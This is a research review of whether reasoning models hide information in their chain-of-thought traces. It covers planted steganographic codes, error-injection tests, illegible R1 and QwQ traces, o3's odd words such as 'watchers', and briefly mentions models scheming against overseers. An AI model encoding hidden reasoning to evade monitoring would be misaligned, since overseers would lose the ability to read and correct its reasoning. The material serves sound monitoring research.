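The usual sample-size formulas give q for a shift of a given size, but not the size of the shift a real code would cause. To measure that, the experimenter needs a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a known fault. Planting several faults also shows whether a test can distinguish them.

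### Three faults and three scores

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* planted three faults in versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The tasks were the alternating-string problem, calculating dates and business days, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The training data for each fault had 5,000 examples per task, each with a question, a trace and the right answer.

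In the encoded version, a codebook replaced the digits and task words in the traces with words from another subject but left the logic unchanged. In the irrelevant version, the trace came from another task, so the model would have to work out its answer without showing the reasoning in the trace. In the after-the-fact version, the prompt stated the answer and the trace only justified it. A control version was trained on the original traces.

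The researchers tracked three scores during training. Paraphrasability compares the probability of the answer before and after the trace is reworded, and Necessity compares it with and without the trace. Substantivity has the same form as Necessity but replaces the trace with one of the same length from another task, so it stays close to zero if any trace would have worked equally well. The researchers expected each fault to lower a different score.

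| Version | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
| Irrelevant | unchanged | unchanged | falls |
| After the fact | falls | no prediction | no prediction |

They measured the changes with Cohen's d, a common effect size:

d = (mean score before training − mean score now) / standard deviation

A positive d means the score has fallen. The researchers calculated d at training steps 14, 30, 46 and 62, and all the values they plot are within about 1.5 of zero.

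Each fault lowered its own score more than the control training did, but the timing differed. The effects on Necessity in the after-the-fact version and on Substantivity in the irrelevant version both grew as training continued, and the Substantivity effect ended well above the control. In the encoded version, the effect on Paraphrasability was clearest at the early checkpoints and then tended to fade, as it did on the grid task. Testing only the finished model would therefore have given a weaker signal of the encoded fault.

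The scores did not always distinguish between the faults. On the date task, the encoded version's Substantivity was still below its starting value at step 62, which is the expected sign of an irrelevant trace. An after-the-fact trace might also lower Paraphrasability or Substantivity, so attributing a fall in either score to a particular fault requires checking Necessity first.

Part of the trouble was that some of the planted models lost the ability to do the task. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before training and at step 62.

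| Version | Alternating strings | Dates | Largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 97 → 97 | 95 → 91 | 97 → 99 |
| Encoded | 92 → 94 | 85 → 87 | 96 → 61 |
| Irrelevant | 92 → 98 | 90 → 11 | 92 → 48 |
| After the fact | 100 → 99 | 97 → 98 | 98 → 100 |

On the dates task, the irrelevant version learned to write about something else but stopped getting the answers right, so it had mostly lost its reasoning rather than moved it into the activations. The fall in Substantivity on that task shows that the score responds to a trace with no bearing on the answer, but it doesn't show that the score detects invisible reasoning. The researchers suggest that such losses may also explain some of the other deviations. On the grid task, for example, a model that had become worse at reasoning in its code may have relied on the code less, which would weaken the Paraphrasability signal.

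That signal was small. With GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser, the encoded version's average Paraphrasability was −0.048, with a standard deviation of 0.058. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it was −0.037 or −0.020, depending on the paraphrasing mode. A score of −0.048 corresponds to a fall in the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89. If healthy traces averaged zero with the same spread, a coded trace would score below a healthy one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Comparing about 23 traces of each kind would usually reveal the difference, but testing a single trace would not.

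This is a surprisingly small drop for a code that carried the digits of the working. The paraphraser may have preserved the code, since a language model that tries to keep a sentence's meaning will probably keep a noun that stands where a number should be. The test prompt also contained the codebook, which could have helped the model read whatever survived. Either way, the code used conspicuous content words, so the result is weak evidence about whether paraphrasing would detect a code in commas or line breaks.

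### A code that the model writes but doesn't read

Schulz and colleagues did plant codes in surface features, but tested them differently. In their experiments, a model answers an ordinary question while recording each step of a hidden calculation in surface features of its answer. They switched off the separate reasoning trace, so the visible answer was the only text where the model could store anything. In one hidden task, the model keeps a running total and records its remainder after division by 2 or 3. In another, a shell game, it follows a ball as five cups change places.

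They first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The trained model recorded 69 per cent of the values correctly in a five-step calculation where guessing would give 50 per cent. It always recorded the first value correctly, but from the third value on it was close to chance. Two values that are nearly always right, followed by three guesses, would average about 69 per cent, so the average does not mean that the model had half-learned every step. Eight frontier models that received only instructions and examples failed in the same way.

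Schulz and colleagues think these models work out the first few values silently and then write them down. Anyone with the key could extract those values from the text, but the model doesn't use the written record to continue the calculation, so scrambling it should leave the hidden answer unchanged. If an edit test showed no effect, that result would correctly reflect how the model reasons, but an investigator who decoded the values might wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning through them.

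The opposite mistake can occur when a model's accuracy rises after it is told to hide its reasoning. Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state correctly 75.6 per cent of the time with one such instruction and 72.1 per cent without it. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions to hide the reasoning also explained the hidden task more fully than the comparison prompt did.

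When Schulz and colleagues added the missing explanation to the comparison prompt, only two models still gained, and with only one of the two codes. In a larger follow-up, the gains were 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points. But the values the researchers decoded from these models' text were right no more often than chance, and responses with more correct values were no more likely to end in the right answer. The gains therefore did not come from information carried in the code. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode something in each sentence made the models go through the task step by step, though they have not tested this.

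### Corrupting one value

Some models did learn to record the whole calculation, and Schulz and colleagues used error injection to test whether those models read their own records. They replaced one hidden value in a model's encoded answer with a wrong one, cut the text there and let the model continue. Each record had nine values, and they corrupted each position 20 times, for a total of 180 continuations per trained model and task.

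Suppose the hidden task keeps a running total of 4, 2, 5 and 7 and records the remainder after dividing each total by 3. The correct record is 1, 0, 2, 0. If the experimenter changes the second value to 1, a model that reads its record will continue with 0 and 1, while a model that recalculates from the prompt will continue with 2 and 0. Any other continuation means the model has failed to keep track of the calculation.

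| Model and hidden task | Later values that follow the error | Later values that return to the truth | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, running total | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running total | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 37% |

These averages combine very different results for errors in different positions. When Schulz and colleagues corrupted the first value in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's running total, only 2.5 per cent of the later values followed the error. The figure rose to 8, 19 and 45 per cent for errors in the next three positions, and to between 80 and 95 per cent for errors further along. In the three shell-game models, it rose from about 20 per cent for an error in the first position to between 65 and 80 per cent for errors in the last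 positions.

Early errors also have more values after them. If every later value counts equally, errors in the first four positions account for 26 of every 36 values in the averages. This may be why Nemotron-3-Super appears in the table to recalculate its running total. Schulz and colleagues find that no model recovers the true values when the error comes after the first three or four positions. With these later errors, Inkling-Small and Qwen carry the error forward, while Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B mostly do neither.

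The failing models had also got no further than the first few values. Two separate measurements therefore put the limit of silent calculation at about three or four steps. A model that records correct values beyond that is probably using the ones it has already written.

Schulz and colleagues call this "good, but not conclusive" evidence that the successful models reason through their records. Part of their argument relies on complexity theory. A model can add up a list in parallel, so it could work out each running total directly from the prompt without reading its own record. The shell game is harder to compute in parallel. Under a standard conjecture, a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves without writing down where the ball is. But this result concerns long sequences, so it doesn't settle whether ten moves are too many.

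Error injection has a different limitation. It puts the model in a situation it would not normally have created, so it shows only whether the model follows the text or its silent calculation when the two disagree. A model might calculate silently when they agree and rely on the text only when they conflict. The models that lost track of the calculation are harder to interpret. The false value clearly disrupted them, but a model that used it in the ordinary way would have carried the error into later steps.

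The method also requires the key to the code. Schulz and colleagues could decode each value and replace it with a wrong one in the same code. An investigator who doesn't know the code can corrupt only the values that a trace states openly. Schulz and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no key. They would place the whole encoded answer under a different hidden question and see which question's answer the model gives. However, the results they report come from error injection.

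### How hard the skill is to learn

A planted code can fairly represent a natural one only if a model could plausibly acquire the natural one. Schulz and colleagues therefore also compared how much training models need for steganographic reasoning and for only hiding a message. They fine-tuned six models on correct examples of one or both hidden tasks, giving 11 combinations of model and task. In six combinations, the model learned to reason through the hidden record, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging. In the other five, the model had not learned to do so when training stopped, after about ten times as many steps as were used for messaging in three cases and twice as many in two. In every combination, the model learned to reason in an undisguised code within 200 steps.

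A model can also learn the skill suddenly. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned the running total, it got no nine-value record completely right until step 4,300. It got fewer than 10 per cent right until about step 9,500, then more than 90 per cent within roughly another 900 steps, so a check at step 9,000 would have given little warning.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the model has to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary text, all within a single forward pass. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation, but it fits the one visible task that models learned easily.

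That task was the packing puzzle, where the ordinary answer doesn't constrain the choices that hold the hidden record. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 correctly recorded all 24 steps of a yes-or-no calculation this way and gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it answered without a trace. The other eight models in that test could not maintain the record.

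With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached perfect records on a nine-step version within about 20 training steps. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, learned to keep the record even when only the final answer earned a reward, although its prompt had described the code. When a false value was injected, the smaller model carried it into 84 per cent of later values and the larger model into 71 per cent, wherever the error occurred.

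GPT-5.5's gain is a useful complement to error injection because nobody had altered the model's text. But the comparison run contained no packing puzzle, so the extra text might have helped the model even without a hidden code. *NEST* controls for this by having models write 400 full stops before they answer. It counts a success only if a model solves a hidden problem without alerting a monitor, and if the model also fails the same problem both after writing the full stops and when answering directly.

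By that standard, the five models in *NEST* almost always failed. Their success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and task, and never above 11 per cent. Models were much better at hiding a sequence that the prompt supplied. The best of 34 models, Claude Opus 4.5, encoded 92 per cent of the numbers correctly in the shortest sequences but 12 per cent in the longest. These results come from prompting models to hide codes in the first letters of sentences, so they don't conflict with what Schulz and colleagues found after training or on the packing puzzle.

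In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the code or asked for one. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues instead trained models against a filter that flagged particular words in the trace, and the models learned to avoid those words. Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning stayed legible and did not look like an answer to a different question. *NEST* likewise classes the resulting code as a cipher rather than steganography. The code is more like the codebook in the OLMo models than a code in spacing, and a monitor might notice it without editing the trace.

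## What have the tests found in ordinary reasoning models?

The baseline is a whole-trace test from 2025 on a model that had not been trained to hide information. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained the underlying base model on either the originals or the paraphrases, and the two resulting models scored almost the same on the MATH dataset. A later evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 used the same kind of test. Neither test could locate a carrier of hidden information, because the paraphraser changed every part of a trace at once.

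The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result also does not rule out a small effect. The paraphraser may have preserved part of a code, which the base model could then have learned. After reading the paraphrases, the experimenter judged that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between form and content. On that assumption, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. In another version of the experiment, deleting 20 per cent of the words at random lowered accuracy considerably, but by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces. If the original wording had contained a fragile code, accuracy should have fallen more for the original traces.

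### Cutting out what nobody can read

Illegible text seems an obvious place to look for hidden reasoning, since the model might be using passages that no reader can follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) gave several open-weight models GPQA science questions without the answer options, and GPT-4o scored how hard each trace was to read. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30, with 29.4 per cent of its traces above 7, and QwQ-32B averaged 3.78. R1's least legible traces ran together unrelated words and fragments from several languages.

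Jose tested whether QwQ used illegible passages in its reasoning by cutting its traces where they became illegible and making it answer immediately. He divided each trace into chunks of 5,000 characters and cut when the illegibility score passed 6. QwQ's accuracy fell. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* cites this result as a sign that text can be useful to a model even when people can't read it.

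But the cut also removes legible steps. Suppose a trace adds 17, 26 and 38. It gives 43 for the first two numbers, inserts a meaningless word, and then adds 38 to get 81. Cutting at the meaningless word removes the second addition, so the model will do worse even if the word had no function. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the cut more precise, but it still removes everything that follows. Letting the model continue reasoning instead of answering at once didn't solve the problem, because the model often wrote at least as much reasoning as the cut had removed.

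A more precise test would delete only the meaningless words. The researcher who had run the Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment proposed training models on traces cleaned this way, and gave a 90 per cent chance that performance would drop by no more than 3 per cent. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose traces were as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3. He had found that capable models could not reliably tell which odd words mattered. One garbled sentence contained the word "three", which was also the final answer. Neither researcher had run the proposed training experiment.

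Jose's other test left the traces intact, which avoids the damage done by cutting them. He sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible traces led to more correct answers. Legibility and accuracy had very little correlation overall, although accuracy rose with legibility on some questions and fell on others. The illegible passages may have done nothing, or they may have worked about as well as the legible reasoning that other traces contained in their place.

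### When the gibberish came from the server

Much of R1's illegible text probably came from how one hosting company ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The traces were much easier to read, and the answers were better.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
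| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the new host scored above 5 for illegibility. The difference in accuracy was largest on questions where the original traces had been hardest to read. Where those traces averaged at least 7, the original answers were wrong 78 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the new host. Both companies appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the gap. A badly configured server could produce both the gibberish and the errors.

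Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning might still help a model, even if it helps less than the legible reasoning the model could have written. Nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run did not rule this out, because it compared the illegible reasoning with better reasoning rather than with no text at all.

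*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a separate re-run that also failed to reproduce R1's illegible traces but did reproduce QwQ's. GPT-4o gave the old R1 traces largely the same scores as before, so a change in the grader could not explain the difference. But other language models given the same grading instructions disagreed substantially with one another about the QwQ traces.

High illegibility scores also had causes other than nonsense. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high. GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the foreign passages and rated almost all of them coherent in context. Traces in which QwQ repeatedly expressed doubt about its work also tended to score higher, even though a reader could follow the doubts. Cutting a trace at a high score could therefore remove ordinary reasoning in Chinese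 or the passage where the model identified a mistake.

In a later test, the same researcher gave QwQ complete traces, sampled several answers after each, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on the same question. Answers were correct more often after more illegible traces, which would fit the idea that the model uses the illegible text. But the relationship disappeared once the researcher controlled for trace length. Longer traces may contain both more useful work and more text that a grader would rate as illegible.

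The evidence that open models depend on text that people cannot read is weak. R1's gibberish mostly disappeared on a better server. QwQ's traces get high scores, but the scores combine several kinds of text, and the cut removes all of them together.

### The odd words in o3's traces

The traces of OpenAI's own models contain strange vocabulary that a faulty host does not explain. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published traces from o3 in a study of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers. The traces repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" where their dictionary meanings made little sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar passages in GPT-5's traces.

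These words are common. A comment under *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, gives some figures. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text, and more often on GPQA science questions than in the scheming tests. In a later OpenAI analysis of alignment tests, the name "Redwood" appeared up to about once every 2,900 tokens of reasoning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the model sometimes used the name when guessing who had designed a test. 1a3orn had suspected that the traces researchers showed were perhaps one in a thousand, but withdrew that claim after seeing the figures.

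A word's high frequency doesn't show that it does anything. To find out, someone would have to remove or replace the word and let the model continue. Neither side in the discussion cites such a test on o3, so the dispute relies on indirect evidence. Outsiders would find the test hard to run because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to its models' raw traces.

### The case that the words are leftovers

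Repetition is the most direct evidence that much of this text has no function. Nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of words it often uses and asked it to think about them until it had worked out what they meant. The trace drifted into the same vocabulary and repeated one 14-word phrase 14 times. If the model was storing information there, it was doing so very inefficiently. The trace also contained no mention of its own similarity to the text o3 was trying to explain.

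The timing of training also supports this reading. OpenAI released some o3 traces from after the model had learned to solve problems but before its safety training. According to Schoen, runs like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer at that stage, so the safety training seems to have caused most of them. Nothing suggests that o3 needed these runs to solve problems, since it could already do so when they were far rarer.

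Nostalgebraist reports seeing nothing like o3's odd vocabulary in traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini or Grok models, including some more capable than o3. This suggests that good reasoning doesn't require such vocabulary. But o3 may still use it to reason, since different models might learn different ways to solve the same problem.

In the essay, 1a3orn tested DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As a trace went on, the model dropped verbs, left out spaces after punctuation and shortened the animals' names. This shorthand often saved no tokens, even though it looked like a compressed private language and DeepSeek had trained the model with a penalty for long traces. The abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, for example, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out.

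1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the notes people make when they work quickly. The traces even contained a mistake that is common when people type Chinese by sound. The last character of one phrase was wrong but had the same pronunciation as the right one.

Spacing and punctuation changed steadily through the traces. Imitation is the simpler explanation, but an investigator searching for hidden carriers could easily mistake the pattern for a code. However, the token counts do not show whether later steps depend on the missing spaces, because a code can store information without making the text shorter.

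### The case that the model uses them

Schoen agrees that the repeated runs are probably useless but argues that many single uses are not. In some traces, o3 seems to use "Myself" for the part of the model that writes the reasoning and "ChatGPT" for the assistant that answers the user. Jose's example is "watchers", which in several traces seems to mean the people overseeing the model. A reader who had seen only one trace might take it for another stray word.

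The traces from before safety training also support this side. They contain few of the repetitive runs, yet words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" are already common. Schoen says that some terms also changed meaning during a stage of training that rewarded the model for solving problems. We would expect this if the model gradually put the words to use, but it could also happen by chance, because rewarding correct answers does little to keep the meanings of words fixed.

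Schoen rejects arguments based on o3's failure to explain its own vocabulary. A model may process words in a question differently from words it has just written in its reasoning, much as people can struggle to understand hurried notes that made sense when they wrote them. Until someone tests the words inside a trace, the model's confusion about them elsewhere is weak evidence of how it uses them in its reasoning.

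Readable traces from other companies also don't show what happens when training leaves the trace alone. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it trained earlier Claude models directly on their reasoning, and later models learned partly from those models' traces. Schoen thinks this is why Claude's traces look like ordinary English. Nostalgebraist replies that OpenAI also trained o3's traces directly during safety training, and that this made them harder to read. He asks what observation could count against the view that traces drift by default if every readable model is treated as a special case.

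Much of the disagreement is about what causes strange language. The two sides agree more than they seem to about whether a particular word affects an answer. Nostalgebraist expects that deleting all the odd words from o3's traces would do some harm, because the model has adapted to writing them. He thinks the odd language ranges from useless loops to uses that may help but are hard to interpret.

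A comment under *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests how to reconcile the two readings. Models may produce gibberish by accident and then learn to use some of it if nothing in training discourages them. Different experiments could then find gibberish that the model ignores, gibberish that it uses but that ordinary words can replace, or gibberish that can't be replaced without lowering performance.

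In o3's reasoning, deleting a word and replacing it would test different things. If deleting "watchers" changed the answers but replacing it with "overseers" did not, the word would be jargon. A monitor could learn its meaning from enough examples, so it would not stay hidden for long. If "overseers" changed the answers as much as deletion did, the particular word would matter in a way its apparent meaning did not explain. So far, there is no good evidence that either "watchers" or the long runs are a code. "Watchers" seems more likely to be jargon, and the long runs seem more likely to be leftover habit.

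### Language drift in small models

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* studies the cause of strange language in models small enough to train repeatedly. The researchers trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In some runs the models learned to imitate worked solutions, while the others used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

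To measure how readable the traces were, the researchers showed parts of them to three other language models, which had to guess the final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses matched that answer less often after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while the other two had to learn more of the method.

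The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and offers a 30 per cent discount. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that "The cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount and correctly gave the cost of grooming as $70. Taken literally, the quoted sentence gives the price of the dog itself. This is a small, natural case of a model using a phrase outside its ordinary meaning, although anyone who knows the question can see what happened.

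To check whether the models used their own reasoning traces, the researchers replaced them with traces from other questions. The average probability of the original answer fell by about 0.92 in one Qwen run, but by only 0.05 in one Gemma run trained by imitation. Every drop was statistically significant, but the differences in size suggest that some models relied on their traces far less than others.

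A second check gave each model increasingly long portions of its own trace. In nearly every run, the original answer became more probable as more of the trace appeared. The exception was again the Gemma model trained by imitation, at checkpoints chosen to match the accuracy of the Gemma model trained by reinforcement. Both checks suggest that most of these models needed the content of their traces. Neither shows whether the unusual phrasing itself helped, because swapping traces also changes the numbers, and shortening a trace removes whole steps.

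The paper's mathematical argument goes further and claims that limiting language drift must also limit reward. This depends on a broad definition. It measures drift as the KL divergence between human and model distributions over traces and answers together, so a model can drift without changing how it writes. Suppose people's reasoning on a problem leads to a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A model that writes the same traces but gives a wrong answer after 1 per cent of them has drifted by

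0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.14 nats

If the model errs once in a million times, the drift is 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper acknowledges that the drift in its proof can come entirely from the answers. It argues that a model which reaches right answers through traces that lead people to wrong answers must be reading those traces differently. That is plausible for a task most people fail, but the theorem does not show that a more accurate model must write less readable traces.

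### Can models control how they write their reasoning?

To hide information deliberately, a model would need some control over its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this control. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case, avoid certain words or add a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

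Thirteen models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised its score slightly. OpenAI also used automated search to find prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

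Among open-weight models, larger ones had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning both reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. If this pattern holds, training that improves models' reasoning may also make it harder for them to shape the text on purpose.

These low scores are better evidence against a complete, deliberate disguise than against a small signal. A hidden signal needs only a few reliable choices, while an instruction to write in lower case applies to the whole trace. A low score for whole traces does not by itself imply poor control over each sentence. If one violation fails a trace of 144 sentences, a model that followed the rule in 98.7 per cent of sentences, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct trace only about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many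 sentences, it would do so about 2 per cent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, however, and many models may ignore an instruction almost completely.

Length could also explain part of the fall in control when models reason for longer, since a longer trace gives them more chances to break a rule. Scoring each sentence would help separate that effect from a real loss of control.

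The test also measures how well models follow instructions, but an accidental code would not come from instructions. Training alone could link a choice of words to an intermediate result. The experiments with planted codes showed that some models can learn such a link if researchers train them for long enough. OpenAI notes that its instructions are a stand-in for the behaviour of a model that tries to avoid monitoring without being told to, and that they cover only some of the ways a model could shape its trace.

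### Surface edits on frontier models

No one appears to have published a study that swaps synonyms or changes punctuation, formatting or spacing sentence by sentence in a frontier model's reasoning trace and measures how its answers change. The hint-transplant experiment did not test this, because it used a small model and left the wording intact.

Developers do report other measurements of their models' traces. OpenAI said it would include controllability scores in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports Apollo Research's finding that non-Latin script made up 0.55 per cent of that model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them and were more common when the reasoning became repetitive.

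That is a 34-fold increase in a feature that a program can detect easily. But we can't tell from a count whether a change of language is harmless or a choice that affects the answer. The developer already has the access needed to test this directly, by translating the foreign words into English, one sentence at a time, and letting the model continue.

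## What else does an edit disturb besides a hidden signal?

If translating a foreign word in a trace changes the model's answers, the word may have carried hidden information, or the translation may have shifted the meaning slightly, changed the tokens around it, or introduced a phrase the model would not have written there. An experimenter has to rule out these side effects of the translation before claiming to have found a signal. A real signal can also look absent if the model ignores or repairs the edit.

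### Small changes of meaning

Near-synonyms often differ in strength. Changing "must" to "should" in "The total must be 48" makes the claim sound less certain, and a reasoning model may be more likely to recheck the sum. If it then finds a mistake, the answer changes because of the word's ordinary meaning rather than a hidden signal.

Having another model approve each edit doesn't remove this risk. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to delete punctuation and common words such as "the" and "in" from test questions, but only where this left the meaning unchanged. All four models they tested still did worse, losing between 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points on the academic questions of MMLU and between 2.8 and 6.1 on BABILong-4k, which scatters a few relevant facts through a long text. Mistral-7B's score on BABILong-4k fell from 37.3 to 31.2 per cent, slightly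 lower than the 32.2 per cent it got when the researchers removed all punctuation.

Some of this loss may have come from real changes in meaning. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to delete whatever contributed least if deleting everything would have changed the text's meaning. They don't report deleting the same number of other words for comparison, so we can't tell how much loss any deletion of that size would have caused. They also edited questions rather than reasoning traces.

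One control is to try several substitutes for the same word. For "must", "has to" is close in meaning, "should" is weaker, and "might" is weaker still. If the answers shift more as the substitute moves further from the original meaning, the change in meaning is the likely cause. If "has to" shifts them as much as "might" does, meaning is a poor explanation.

### The same text in different tokens

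Adding a space can change how the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, divides the neighbouring words. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example from a program that calls a function named "factorial". Without a space between the dot and the function's name, the tokeniser produces ".factor" and "ial", but with one it produces a dot and the whole word "factorial". The space doesn't change what the program does, yet the model translated the program into another programming language correctly only when the space was there.

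Li and colleagues applied 24 such changes, one at a time, to Java and Python code. Six changed the style of names, for example by replacing capital letters with underscores, and 18 added optional spaces. Nine models had to repair, summarise or translate the code, always choosing the most likely token. The researchers then calculated

sensitivity = outputs that switched between correct and incorrect / inputs that the rule changed

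Average sensitivity was 9.26 per cent for names and 8.29 per cent for spacing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest model in the study, averaged 6.09 per cent across all the rules but reached 60 per cent on one of them.

Averaged across the models, the rules changed accuracy by only −2.90 to +0.32 percentage points, because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. An experimenter who changed the spacing in 100 problems might find that eight answers had switched between right and wrong, and suspect a hidden code, even though total accuracy looked normal.

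Changes in how words are split explain only part of the sensitivity to these edits. When a spacing rule changed how names were split, Llama-3-70B's outputs switched in 11.89 per cent of cases, compared with 7.24 per cent when the splits stayed the same. The rarity of the edited form may explain some of the rest. Putting a space inside empty brackets was among the most disruptive changes, and in Java code on GitHub the spaced form is only 0.14 per cent as common as the unspaced one.

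These results concern code in a prompt, and ordinary prose in a trace may be less fragile. The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to spacing. Li and colleagues cite another study in which models trained to follow instructions kept most of their accuracy when text was split into unusual tokens.

To control for this effect, an experimenter can tokenise both versions of the trace, list every token that differs, and choose edits that leave the tokens of neighbouring words unchanged. The experimenter should tokenise the unedited trace from its text instead of reusing the tokens the model generated, because a model can write a word in several short tokens where the tokeniser would use one long one. Otherwise, the two versions could differ in places the experimenter never edited.

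### Punctuation as a store of context

Deleting a comma or a line break can also remove activations that the model uses later. A comma has little meaning of its own, but its activations may summarise the phrase before it.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested a model on short stories about the moods of several people. Replacing the activations at the phrases before the commas lowered its performance by 38 per cent, and replacing only those at the commas lowered it by 37 per cent. In another test, the ratio of the punctuation's importance to that of the phrases rose from 0.29 with no extra tokens in the prompt to 1.15 with 22. The researchers describe this as a first step, but reasoning traces are thousands of tokens long, so the same trend could make punctuation matter more there.

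Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how much earlier text someone could recover from a single token. They combined the token's activations from every layer into one list of numbers, eᵢ, and trained a model to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The score for token i is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the words before the token. A lower score means that the activations contain more of the context. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns had some of the highest. This shows where context is available, but not whether the model uses it.

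Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested more directly whether models use punctuation. They trained three models on small logic problems, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. They then set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, and counted the punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed. They also set all activations except those at the punctuation to zero, and counted the punctuation as sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

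Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in only one of a DeepSeek model's 24 and none of a Gemma model's. In another test, the researchers copied the activations at a story's first full stop into a different story. When they did this at the DeepSeek model's fourth layer, it answered according to the first story about 60 per cent of the time, while the test had little effect on Gemma. A punctuation edit that is harmless in one model could therefore disrupt another.

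In the closest evidence on reasoning traces, punctuation plays a smaller role. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two models write out solutions to school mathematics problems. They copied the activations at one token of a solution into a run where the same model had to answer without showing any working, and checked whether it answered correctly. Copying from a verb produced a correct answer 41.8 per cent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 47.4 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 16.1 and 22.0 per cent for punctuation. Qwen answered 19.8 per cent of the problems correctly without any copying, so copying from punctuation helped it very little.

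A control for this effect should keep the number of punctuation marks the same. The experimenter could move several optional commas to other equally acceptable places. The model would still have as many commas at which to gather context, but a code that depended on their positions would break. Replacing a comma with a dash also keeps a token in place, though the dash may change the emphasis.

### Text that the model ignores or repairs

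Disturbances like these can produce a shift when there is no hidden signal. An edit can also fail to reveal a real signal if the edited text is so unlike the model's own that it doesn't affect the model's output.

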